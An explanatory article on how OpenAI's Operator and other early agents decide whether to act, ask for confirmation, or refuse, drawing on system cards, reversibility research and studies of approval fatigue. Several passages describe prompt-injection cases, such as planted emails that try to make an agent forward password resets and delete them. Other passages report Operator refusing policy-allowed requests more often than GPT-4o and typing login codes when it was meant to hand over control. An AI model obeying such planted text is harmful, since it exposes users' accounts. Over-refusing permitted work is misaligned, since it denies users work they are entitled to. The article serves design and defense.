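# Why early AI agents refuse risky actions such as sending email or deleting calendar events

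## What the first consumer agents would not do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking steps itself, such as clicking in a browser or calling another program. Instead of just suggesting a restaurant, as a chatbot might, an agent can open the restaurant's booking page and reserve the table. This makes its mistakes more serious than a bad suggestion in a chat, which wastes a moment of the reader's time. An email to the wrong person, for example, has already gone by the time anyone notices. Developers of agents therefore have to decide, as they rarely did with chatbots, which steps an agent should take alone, which it should take only with the user's approval, and which it should decline even when an honest user makes an ordinary request.

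OpenAI released an early consumer agent, Operator, on 23 January 2025. It used a web browser on the user's behalf. *Introducing Operator* (2025) described it as a research preview, meaning an early release to a limited group of users, made partly to learn how the product behaves. At first, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use it. In Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*, Casey Newton noted that Anthropic had offered developers a similar ability since October 2024. He also noted that, in the same week as OpenAI's launch, Google had announced that Gemini on phones could work across apps, for instance by looking up sports fixtures and creating calendar entries for them. Newton thought Operator was the most ambitious of these launches. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI made Operator part of ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent.

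### Screenshots, clicks and consequences

OpenAI calls the model inside Operator the Computer-Using Agent, or CUA. It combines the image understanding of GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, with further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that succeeds. CUA works from an image of the screen and uses a virtual mouse and keyboard, so it needs no special connection to the sites it visits.

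OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), a research post from the same day, describes a loop. The model receives a screenshot, reasons in text about what the screen shows, what it has done so far and what to do next, and then clicks, scrolls or types. A new screenshot starts the next round. The loop runs until the model judges the task finished or needs something from the user.

In the launch livestream, transcribed in GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025), a presenter walked through one such run. The team had given Operator a picture of a shopping list and asked it to buy the items through Instacart, a grocery delivery service. One screenshot showed the search results for eggs. The model's summarised reasoning was to add organic eggs to the cart, and it clicked "Add". The next screenshot showed the eggs in the cart, so the model then searched for spinach.

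OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document released with Operator, distinguishes tasks from actions. A task is what the user wants done, such as buying groceries, and an action is one step the agent takes towards it, such as a click. The distinction is useful because risk is concentrated in particular steps. In OpenAI's example of buying shoes, searching for them and opening the checkout page commit the user to nothing, and only the last click spends money. That click is a state-changing action, one that alters something outside the conversation, such as sending, buying or deleting.

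The harm from a wrong state-changing action depends largely on its reversibility, meaning how easily and fully someone can undo its effects. The presenter who had Operator book a restaurant table in the livestream called the booking "sort of irreversible", then immediately corrected himself because a diner can cancel. An email is harder to undo, since the sender can apologise but cannot make the recipient forget what it said.

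### Act, ask, watch, hand over, refuse

Operator took most actions without asking for permission, including searching, scrolling and adding items to carts. A wrong item in a cart does little harm until someone buys it.

OpenAI wanted Operator to ask for confirmation before a state-changing action and continue only if the user approved. In an example from the system card, a user asks for an email requesting a password reset. Operator writes the email in the user's account and then asks, "Would you like me to send it?" In the livestream, a presenter wanted a table for two at 7 pm. Operator found only 7:45, asked whether that would do, and asked again before booking, by which time the table was gone.

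On some sensitive sites, Operator supplements its final request for confirmation with watch mode, which pauses the agent whenever the user stops watching. If Operator is sorting a mailbox and the user switches to another tab, the work stops until the user comes back. A round-up of early reports in the newsletter thezvi said this made Operator a lot less useful for email, and raised the question of how many people would try to get round the rule by keeping several computers active. The complaint is fair, because much of the appeal of delegating a chore is being able to do something else meanwhile. OpenAI's reason for the rule was that the agent might inadvertently share sensitive information on an email service. Asking for confirmation before the final click does not prevent a leak that happens earlier.

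Users had to enter passwords and card numbers themselves. The agent handed them the browser for these steps and resumed afterwards, a process called takeover. When the livestream team tried to buy basketball tickets on StubHub, a ticket resale site, Operator reached the login and asked for help. The presenter took control, logged in and finished the purchase himself. OpenAI promised that Operator would not collect or screenshot what a user entered during takeover.

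The last response is proactive refusal, where the agent declines a lawful task because a mistake would do too much harm, whatever the user says. Operator should refuse to move a customer's savings from one bank account to another, for example, even if the customer offers to approve the transfer. The tasks OpenAI named include banking transactions, buying and selling stocks, and "high-stakes decisions", such as deciding on a job application. The company presented these limits as temporary, introducing them in the research post with the words "For now".

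All of this describes what OpenAI intended, but Operator behaved somewhat differently when Newton spent an afternoon with it. He wanted the price of an Uber to the airport, and Uber's site demanded a login, a step at which Operator was supposed to ask the user to take over. Instead, Newton reported a tedious exchange in which he gave Operator his email address, his phone number and the code Uber had texted him, and Operator typed each of them into the browser. No harm came of it, but a published rule about what an agent will do is weaker evidence than a record of the agent doing it, and the dispute over email depends on that difference.

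### Other reasons an agent stops short

When an early agent failed to clear an appointment, the cause may have been caution, poor ability or both. OpenAI listed calendars and slideshows among the interfaces that gave Operator trouble. A columnist for the NZ Herald, who spent a week with Operator in February 2025, got it to book a restaurant, make a meme and change a Facebook privacy setting, but it failed to get the date right on a calendar. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a full computer desktop, CUA succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people. Its reliability also varied widely by task. In OpenAI's small trials, it built a shopping list in the to-do app Todoist ten times out of ten, but completed a house search with several conditions only three times out of ten.

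Email is a clearer case because the model could clearly send it. When OpenAI tested the model with its safeguards removed, one of the errors it recorded was an email sent to the wrong recipient. OpenAI's published example of an OSWorld prompt suggests that the company regarded asking for confirmation as separate from the skill under test. The prompt gives the model full authority to act and adds, "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation," which would be pointless unless the model tended to ask.

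OpenAI's Operator could not use some websites. Every's *We Tried OpenAI's New Agent* (2025), an account by a media company with early access, reported that Reddit and many other sites blocked AI agents. OpenAI also kept Operator off Figma, a design tool that needs a lot of computing, and YouTube, which a competitor owns. It did so for performance and legal reasons, not because a mistake on those sites would do more harm.

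Refusal of malicious requests is the limit most easily confused with proactive refusal, because the agent declines in both cases. In the system card's example, a user asks Operator to order regulated chemicals to a home address, and Operator answers that it cannot help with transactions involving regulated substances. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the task would still be harmful if the agent did it perfectly. OpenAI wants to prevent illegal drug purchases even when the agent makes no mistakes, whereas the danger in a bank transfer the customer wants is that the agent will choose the wrong payee or add an extra zero. OpenAI drew much the same distinction by placing harmful tasks under one heading and proactive refusals under another, where it grouped them with confirmations as remedies for the model's own mistakes.

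The line between preventing misuse and preventing mistakes is not always clear. The system card lists stock trading both as a task too risky for the model and, where it breaks the rules on regulated activity, as a forbidden use of the product. Deciding on a job application is also hard to classify, because people may object to a machine making that decision however well it does so. Some lawful tasks were banned for reasons that had little to do with either malice or mistakes. The instructions to Operator that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted three days after launch told it to refuse tasks related to alcohol, cigarettes and song lyrics.

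Another danger is prompt injection, which is text in a web page or message that an agent wrongly obeys as if it came from its user. A presenter in the livestream gave a crude example, a website that tells Operator to wire it $100. Email is particularly exposed to subtler attacks because an inbox is full of text by strangers, and an agent with access to it can also send messages out. OpenAI trained the model to ignore such text and added a second model, which the presenter compared to antivirus software, to watch the screen and pause the run if something looked suspicious. Confirmation also helps, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction must still, if it follows its rules, show the user the email before sending it.

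### Did Operator refuse to send email?

Accounts of the launch disagree about which actions OpenAI's Operator would refuse. TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported that Operator would refuse to send email or delete calendar events, although the model was capable of sending email, and that this restriction would change. Dataconomy made the same claim a day later, gave security as the reason, and added that OpenAI had offered no timeline for the change. The claim appears to come from an OpenAI support document on Operator's limitations, which Puppetry's *OpenAI launches an AI agent that can perform tasks autonomously*, a blog post by a seller of video software, paraphrases but does not quote.

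OpenAI's own launch documents assign the responses differently.

| Action or task | OpenAI's system card | OpenAI's launch post | Puppetry's account of the support document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Confirm | Confirm | Refuse |
| Deleting a calendar event | Confirm | Not mentioned | Refuse |
| Financial transactions | Confirm | Confirm (submitting an order) | Refuse |
| Banking transactions | Refuse | Refuse | Not listed separately |
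| Buying or selling stocks | Refuse | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| High-stakes decisions or tasks | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The top three rows cover the examples OpenAI gave when it explained its confirmation policy in the system card: conducting financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. Puppetry lists the same three as refusals, plus some unspecified higher-stakes tasks. The match is probably not a coincidence. Either OpenAI's support staff and safety staff used the same list of risky actions but attached different responses to it, or "will not do this without your approval" was shortened to "will not do this" somewhere between OpenAI and its readers.

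The refusal list also cannot be taken literally, because an agent that refused every financial transaction could not order groceries or buy event tickets, and OpenAI advertised Operator for both. The secondary reports are also careless about which response goes with which task. Puppetry wrote, a few paragraphs before the list of refusals, that Operator would ask for confirmation before sending an email. Dataconomy wrote that banking transactions required the user's supervision, when OpenAI had said that Operator would decline them. OpenAI used its own terms inconsistently too. In its launch post, logins and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles sites use to keep out bots) called for takeover, but in its research post of the same day, the company listed both under "user confirmation".

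The evidence that Operator asked for confirmation is better. It comes first-hand from three OpenAI documents published on launch day, including the system card, which has a screenshot of a drafted email and the question that followed. The instructions that Willison posted on 26 January also required Operator to confirm before deleting things or sending a message. When OpenAI put a newer model into Operator in May 2025, it again listed refusal for the highest-risk tasks, confirmation before finalising transactions and watch mode on sites such as email. Together, the screenshot, the instructions and watch mode make a blanket ban on sending email at launch improbable, though watch mode alone would be weak evidence because an agent can read and label mail under supervision without sending any.

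This evidence establishes OpenAI's policy more firmly than Operator's actual behaviour. OpenAI chose the screenshot as an example, and there is no equivalent for calendar events. The closest is a second example in the system card, in which Operator has selected a batch of old notification emails and asks whether to delete them. Newton's tests covered walking tours, a lesson plan, groceries and the Uber fare, but not sending email or deleting calendar events.

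Some users may well have seen a flat refusal. OpenAI acknowledged that it had tuned Operator to be especially cautious for the first release, and that the agent refused requests allowed by OpenAI's own policy substantially more often than GPT-4o did. Operator could also fail to ask for confirmation when it should have. In OpenAI's tests, the finished product asked in 92% of the cases that needed it. So a Pro subscriber who told Operator to send an email in late January 2025 most likely got a draft and a request for confirmation, might have got a refusal, and occasionally may have found that Operator had sent the email without asking.

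## How an action is judged too risky

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI took advice from its legal, security and policy teams and wrote a policy on when the agent should act, ask or refuse. In the system card, OpenAI explains how it built the policy and gives some examples of the results.

### From the task to the safeguard

OpenAI began with the tasks users might set and worked out which actions the model could take to complete them. It then sorted the tasks and actions by severity of risk, considering how much harm a mistake could do to the user or others and how easy the result would be to reverse. Finally, it added safeguards for the risky ones.

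In the shoe-buying example, the risky action is the purchase. A mistake leaves the user with the wrong shoes, which OpenAI thought would inconvenience and frustrate them. This harm is small, and many shops accept returns, but OpenAI still required a safeguard before the purchase. So even a small possible harm was enough reason for the agent to ask the user, but it refused only when the possible harm was much greater, as with stock trading.

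How serious a mistake is doesn't depend only on whether it can be undone. OpenAI gave a typo in a sent email as an example of a very minor mistake, although the sender can't take it back. In testing, the model also set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date. The date takes seconds to correct, but the user might miss a dose before anyone notices the error. OpenAI called mistakes "easily reversed" only if someone could put them right within a few minutes, and it listed the reminder among those that were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe.

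OpenAI's description of the policy has no scores and no rule for weighing harm against reversibility, so an outsider can't be sure how OpenAI would classify a new action. In OpenAI's examples, though, the agent asks for confirmation before single actions, such as sending an email, and refuses whole tasks, such as trading stocks. This is probably because asking for approval works best when a single click causes the harm. When an agent decides on a job application, the risk is spread across all the reading and comparing it does beforehand, so a final "Shall I reject this candidate?" gives the user little to check.

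Rating actions one at a time can also understate the risk of an early step. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back, argues that an irreversible action early in a task limits every later correction, so the harm it can do includes everything that follows from it. For example, if an agent books a non-refundable flight for the wrong week, it will then reserve a hotel for the wrong week too, even if it uses the hotel's website correctly.

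### Degrees of reversibility

In classical work on automated planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions before they run and replaces this yes-or-no test with a graded score. The system also works out the recovery steps in advance, so whoever approves the action can see what undoing it would involve.

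In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) at Apple and the University of Washington studied the consequences of letting an agent operate phone apps. They first graded actions by whether they could be reversed instantly, in several steps, or only with outside help. The 12 experts who attended their workshops found this too simple. Some actions can be undone only for a limited time, such as a message that the sender can retract within two minutes. Others become harder to reverse as they progress. A customer can cancel an order before it ships, but has to return the goods afterwards. Undoing an action may also leave traces, such as the edit history of a shared document, or have effects of its own, such as an email confirming that an order was cancelled.

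*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from a small Singapore firm, uses a five-class scale and sets three conditions for calling an action fully restorable. Someone must have a complete record of the earlier state. The user, or the agent acting for the user, must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

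| Class | When it applies | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three conditions | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget the user approved earlier |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; also covers changes to access and passwords | Ask every time |
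| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good or has other effects that nobody can recall or make up for | Never act without explicit authorisation |

People often disagree about how to apply such definitions. Zhang and colleagues had two trained annotators label each recorded action, and the pair agreed on its reversibility only 55.5% of the time. They agreed 95.0% of the time on whether the agent could proceed, should check with the user or should leave the action to the user. Easy cases may explain part of that gap, because the annotators also labelled recordings of mostly harmless browsing from two older collections. When Sufi reviewed 148 labels in his own firm's catalogue of agent tools, his ratings matched 75 of them, and he chose a higher class for 67 of the rest. He worked with AI suggestions and approved most ratings in batches, so Waghmare and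 Sufi don't claim the result measures accuracy. Still, both exercises suggest that reversibility is less objective than it sounds.

### What severity and reversibility leave out

OpenAI's method counts harm to "others" as well as to the user, but its most common safeguard asks only the user whether to proceed. A user can accept the risk of getting the wrong shoes, but can't accept on a colleague's behalf the risk that an email will reveal the colleague's salary. Zhang and colleagues added a separate category for effects on other people after their workshops, partly because recipients can't "unsee" sensitive information. An inappropriate message may also change what recipients think of the apparent sender, even if an agent wrote it.

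The danger behind watch mode, a leak of private data before the final click, also exists outside email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the example of an agent typing personal information into an online form when the user didn't expect to share it. Reading sensitive data is also a risk. It may change nothing in a system, but disclosure "cannot always be undone", according to *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for companies that deploy agents. The guide describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent sends, but the agent has already read the records and may be able to disclose them by another route.

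Some accounts are risky because they give access to others. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, says email is particularly dangerous because so many other accounts send their password resets there. Descope sells login security, so Bhargava has a commercial interest in the warning, but anyone who has reset a password by email can confirm how this works. An agent that can read an inbox may therefore be able to get into a bank account, even if the inbox contains nothing about money.

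OpenAI's guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential thing an agent can do before someone or something else must make an independent decision. For an agent with an inbox and a browser, that might be resetting the password to the user's bank and logging in. Rating "read an email" on its own would miss this risk.

The law is a further constraint, particularly on decisions about people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. These exceptions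 come with safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention. According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, the UK has replaced Article 22 in its own version of the law with Articles 22A to 22D.

Asking the user for confirmation doesn't easily solve this problem. If an employer asks an agent to reject job applicants, the consent that matters under Article 22 is the applicant's, which the employer can't give by clicking "approve". An employer who actually reviewed each case would be making the decision, so it would no longer be solely automated. It is much less clear whether quickly approving a list of fifty names counts as human intervention. In July 2025, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT agent to refuse to make high-stakes decisions, such as those on housing, employment or credit, based on highly sensitive personal data. This overlaps considerably with Article 22, but OpenAI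 had explained its earlier refusals by the size of the risk, so the law may have been only one consideration.

### Powers in combination

Individually harmless powers can become dangerous when an agent has them together. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, calls the general problem "excessive agency", and its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. An agent that only needs to summarise one folder of email has excessive functionality if its tools can also send messages, excessive permissions if it can open every folder, and excessive autonomy if it can send those messages without approval.

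Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three powers that an attacker can exploit together: access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. He imagined an email to his own assistant claiming that he wanted his password-reset messages forwarded to a new address and then deleted from his inbox. Reading, forwarding and deleting email are all normal, but an agent that did them in that order would give the attacker access to his accounts and delete the evidence.

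Meta, the owner of Facebook, turned a similar idea into a design rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Meta applied the rule to a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads a spam message telling it to send the inbox's contents to an attacker. The developer can block the attack by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, by denying it access to private data, or by having a person check any draft to an untrusted recipient before the bot sends it. If the bot needs all three properties at once, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval.

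Willison is stricter, and thinks that people who connect their own tools to an agent can stay safe only by avoiding the combination entirely. He and Meta disagree partly about how far anyone can rely on the check. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". Meta accepts human approval, but acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Meta's rule also doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes, so an agent that followed it could still email the wrong person.

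Operator had all three properties whenever it worked in someone's inbox. Meta's rule, published nine months after Operator's launch, would therefore have required supervision but not a ban on sending email. OpenAI provided that supervision through confirmation and watch mode.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule based on combinations of actions, using recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Once an agent had read data, the rule required approval for any later step that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list. The researchers could trace 29 successful attacks in the recordings to a particular action. Their rule would have required approval for that action in all 29 cases, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a step read or wrote data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their rule would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the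 simpler rule.

All 11 extra catches came from treating a web page visit as a possible way to leak data, since an agent can put private information into the address it requests. The result supports looking at combinations, but it does not show how much harm the rule would prevent in use, because the researchers replayed finished runs and could not see what the agents or their users would have done after a pause.

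Combinations depend on the whole set-up, so it makes sense to assess them before switching the agent on. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) announced guidance from Singapore's government for organisations that deploy agents. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarises the factors to consider as the field's tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, the scope and reversibility of actions, the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task. OpenAI's method rates "send an email" regardless of where it occurs, while Singapore's factors would also lead an organisation to consider whether the agent works for a florist or a hospital.

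### Nine actions compared

The table below compares OpenAI's launch policy for Operator with the recovery scale. The classes come from applying Waghmare and Sufi's definitions to these examples, not from ratings in their catalogue.

| Action | What remains after an attempt to undo it | Recovery class | OpenAI's response, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email | Nothing, once someone deletes the draft | R1 | Act |
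| Send it to one person | The recipient's knowledge of its contents | R4 | Confirm |
| Send it to 500 people | The same, for 500 recipients | R4 | Confirm |
| Delete a private calendar event | Nothing, if the service keeps a copy the user can restore | R1; R4 if no copy exists | Confirm |
| Delete a meeting with guests | Cancellation notices and changed plans | R1 or R4, depending on whether the notices count | Confirm |
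| Buy shoes | Postage and some wasted time, if the shop accepts returns | R2 | Confirm |
| Transfer money | Possibly the whole loss, if the recipient keeps it | R3 or R4 | Refuse |
| Trade shares | Any loss from a change in price | R3 or R4 | Refuse |
| Reject a job applicant | The applicant's knowledge of the rejection, and perhaps a lost job | R4 once the applicant hears | Refuse |

Irreversibility alone can't explain what Operator refused. An email to an outsider is in the highest recovery class, while a bank may sometimes recover a mistaken transfer. Yet OpenAI allowed the email with confirmation and refused the transfer, most likely because the possible loss was larger. Waghmare and Sufi's default policy has no equivalent of proactive refusal, because even an R4 action can go ahead if the user explicitly authorises it. A developer who wants the agent to refuse some tasks whatever the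 user says needs a separate judgement about severity or the law.

The recovery scale also doesn't distinguish between an email to one person and an email to 500, although a mistake in the email to 500 could do far more damage. The contents matter too, since a misdirected spreadsheet of salaries could do more harm than a misdirected lunch invitation. By July 2025, OpenAI was accounting for such differences by testing confirmation separately for what it called critical actions, including "high-stakes communications", financial transactions and changes to who can open a document.

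Buying shoes and buying shares get different ratings because a purchase is compensable on this scale only if the cost of undoing it can be known in advance. A shopper can usually find out what returning shoes would cost before buying them. An investor can sell shares bought by mistake, but nobody knows in advance at what price.

The two calendar examples are the hardest to tell apart, because the agent may press the same button in both. If the calendar service lets the user restore deleted events, a dentist's appointment with no guests meets all three conditions for full restoration. A meeting with guests may also reappear in the calendar, but the guests may already have read a cancellation notice and made other plans. Restoring the meeting doesn't withdraw that notice, and may send them a second message that contradicts it.

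When a change triggers incidental notifications, Waghmare and Sufi classify it by whether someone can recover the change itself. Under that rule, the deleted meeting would stay in R1 and the agent could act without asking. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counted the notifications would choose a higher class, which seems right for an agent handling other people's time. OpenAI avoided the problem by requiring confirmation for deleting calendar events in general, though this meant interrupting users over private events too.

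### Fixed categories and changing circumstances

The main weakness of any such list is that risk depends on circumstances the categories leave out. OpenAI's enterprise guide describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The payment may fall under a permitted category, such as "pay an approved supplier", and be within the agent's limit. But renewing the subscription also commits the company to a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to sign.

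Even the same action can be reversible in some circumstances and not in others. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on changing an agent's course mid-task, sorts actions into classes and uses them to give each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1. In its account, the available tools determine the ratio, so a developer knows it before the agent starts. Experiments by Waghmare and Sufi suggest this is optimistic. When they typed text into a plain box on a web page, then closed and reopened the tab, the text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor disappeared in all three. They also found that restoring a saved copy of a file could erase work that someone else had done since. An undo command existed in each case, but whether it worked depended on the browser, the editor or what a colleague had done in the meantime.

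Rough labels also lead to different decisions than detailed ones. Many agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets tools carry hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own, more detailed labels for 481 tools. For 61 of them, whether the agent would have to ask the user depended on which label was used. Their labels were drafts, so the comparison doesn't show which decision was right.

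The alternative is to judge every action in its context, and the judgement could reasonably differ between users. Zhang and colleagues concluded that there was no "one-size-fits-all policy" and suggested that users could set their own. One person might let an agent take any action that affects nobody else, while another might want to approve anything that could change how people see them. But the best model they tested in 2024 matched people's view of an action's impact only 58% of the time, and a version of GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's empty history as highly significant. Those models are old, so the figures are poor evidence of how well current agents could judge impact.

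Categories would still have practical advantages if agents had better judgement. A developer can collect hundreds of examples of sending an email, mark where the agent should ask, train the model on some and test it on others. OpenAI tested Operator's confirmations on 607 tasks in 20 categories, which would have been difficult if the correct response had depended on the details of each user's life. Categories are also easier to explain. A user can remember that the agent asks before sending email, and will notice if it doesn't.

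A definite label can also be proved wrong. Programmers use Git to track changes to a project, and Waghmare and Sufi had labelled saving a version in Git as restorable. When they tested the documented way of undoing a save, it failed to restore everything if the programmer was in the middle of merging two versions. The same test could not have shown a fault in a vaguer instruction to "be careful with important changes", because nobody could say what would count as breaking it.

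Fixed rules also help with security. An agent that judges context from a web page or an email may be relying on text written by an attacker. OpenAI's guide recommends using a model's judgement to flag unclear cases, but says this judgement should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Fixed limits can prevent these effects from happening automatically and leave the agent more freedom elsewhere.

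Waghmare and Sufi combine the two approaches by starting from a cautious class and lowering it only under narrowly defined conditions. For instance, a private file edit can move down to R1 if the system has confirmed that it saved the old version first. An action their software doesn't recognise is classed as R4. They allow no exception for disclosure, so under their default policy an agent would need the user's authorisation even to tell a friend that lunch is at one.

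## When refusing is better than asking

OpenAI banned Operator from making bank transfers. A ban like this can make sense even though a confirmation seems to offer most of the same safety while still getting the job done. Users who check the payee and amount before any money moves will miss some mistakes, and a few of those are very expensive.

### Thirteen errors in 100 tasks

Before adding any safeguards, OpenAI gave Operator's model 100 prompts resembling the purchases, email chores and other tasks it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

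- an email sent to the wrong recipient
- two cases of email labels wrongly removed in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item ordered for food delivery

With only 100 prompts, five errors are compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 11%. None of the five involved a bank transfer or a share trade, so the test is better evidence of how often the model made errors than of how much harm it could do with someone's savings.

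OpenAI then reduced the risk by about 90%, mainly by having Operator ask users for confirmation, but did not explain how it calculated the figure. Operator asked in 92% of the cases that needed it, so if the two figures are comparable, users must have caught about 98% of the errors they were shown. That seems optimistic. Most people would notice the wrong dish in a food order, but they would notice the wrong date on a medication reminder only if they remembered the right one, and they wanted the reminder because they might forget it.

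### Comparing the three choices

Software designers faced the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing long before Operator. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied decision theory to LookOut, a Microsoft research system that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to make an appointment. It then chose whichever of the three options had the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

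LookOut opened the calendar if the user very probably wanted an appointment, did nothing if they probably didn't, and asked if the probability was in between. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted calendar window, but a user who wants the calendar would rather not be asked first. Horvitz also let users set the two thresholds. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a similar modern system, in which a trained controller predicts the utility of acting, gathering more information, asking the user or calling in human help, and picks the option with the highest utility.

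LookOut's mistakes were cheap, because the user could edit or dismiss whatever it proposed. An agent that can send money may cause a loss far larger than the benefit of getting the task right, but the same method applies. A rough comparison needs six quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is wrong
- V, the value to the user of a right action
- L, the loss from a wrong one
- r, the chance that the agent asks first
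- d, the chance that the user catches an error when asked
- c, the cost to the user of being asked

The expected values are then:

- **Act:** (1 − p)V − pL
- **Ask:** (1 − p)V − p(1 − rd)L − rc
- **Refuse:** 0

If the agent asks, the user catches an error with probability rd and prevents the harm, while the remaining share of errors, 1 − rd, gets through. Refusing has a value of zero because it leaves the user where they started.

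Suppose an errand is worth $1 to the user, mostly in saved time, and reading a confirmation takes ten cents' worth of attention. The agent is wrong 5% of the time and asks 92% of the time, and the user catches 90% of the errors the agent asks about. The average value per errand is then 95 cents, or about 86 cents after subtracting about 9 cents for confirmations. The remaining 17.2% of errors get through, which is 0.86% of all errands. Refusing is therefore better than asking once a mistake costs more than $0.858 ÷ 0.0086, or about $100. If tired users catch only half the errors they are asked about, the threshold drops to about $32.

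Asking also has a lower limit, since it is worth the interruption only if a mistake would cost more than c ÷ (pd), about $2 in this example. The table shows how both limits change with the user's attention if the other inputs stay the same.

| Errors the user catches | Act if a mistake costs | Ask if it costs | Refuse if it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Under $2 | $2 to $174 | Over $174 |
| 90% | Under $2 | $2 to $100 | Over $100 |
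| 50% | Under $4 | $4 to $32 | Over $32 |
| 13.6% | Under $15 | $15 to $20 | Over $20 |
| 5% | Under $19 | Never | Over $19 |

Only the 92% comes directly from a test of the finished Operator. The 5% is based on OpenAI's count of hard-to-reverse mistakes. OpenAI tested the model without safeguards and counted mistakes per prompt, whereas p applies to a single action. The $1, the ten cents and the 90% are assumptions.

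The dollar amounts therefore matter less than the ratio between them. With attentive users, refusing is better than asking when a mistake would cost roughly a hundred times what success is worth. If the agent is only saving someone two minutes, sending $5,000 to the wrong account is far above that threshold, and a mistake in an email about lunch is far below it. The threshold rises as agents become more accurate. If the agent were wrong only 1% of the time, refusing would not be better until a mistake cost about $520, so a ban that made sense for the January 2025 model may not make sense for a more accurate one.

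### Approval fatigue

The assumption that users catch 90% of errors is the most doubtful. People who see too many requests start approving them without reading them, a habit called approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) links it to how many jobs the user has to do at once. Someone who asked an agent to book a trip wants the trip booked, but also has to check the agent's choices and foresee where each step might lead.

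The best figures on how often users approve an agent's requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. High approval rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 95% of the requests from an agent that is right 95% of the time.

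Anthropic commissioned an experiment that gives better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 5%, according to the table above, asking is never the best choice, because the user approves nearly everything. The agent might as well do errands where a mistake would cause little harm and refuse those where it would cause a lot.

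Those results may be too pessimistic for email and shopping. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone risking their own money, and a line of code is harder to read than "Send this to Anna?" Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated replacement for these requests. Its usage data suggests that people look harder at some decisions. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

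Studies of browser agents are closer to Operator's situation. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, a browser agent that asks before irreversible actions. One participant, whose task was to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart, ended up ordering garlic puffs and fries as well. The participant believed the agent's log, which showed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two. On a harder task, comparing the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, ten of the twelve finished attempts gave the wrong answer.

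Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The samples are small, but they suggest a problem that closer attention wouldn't solve. A confirmation may be based on the agent's assumptions, and a user who checks only the confirmation can't see where it differs from the real page.

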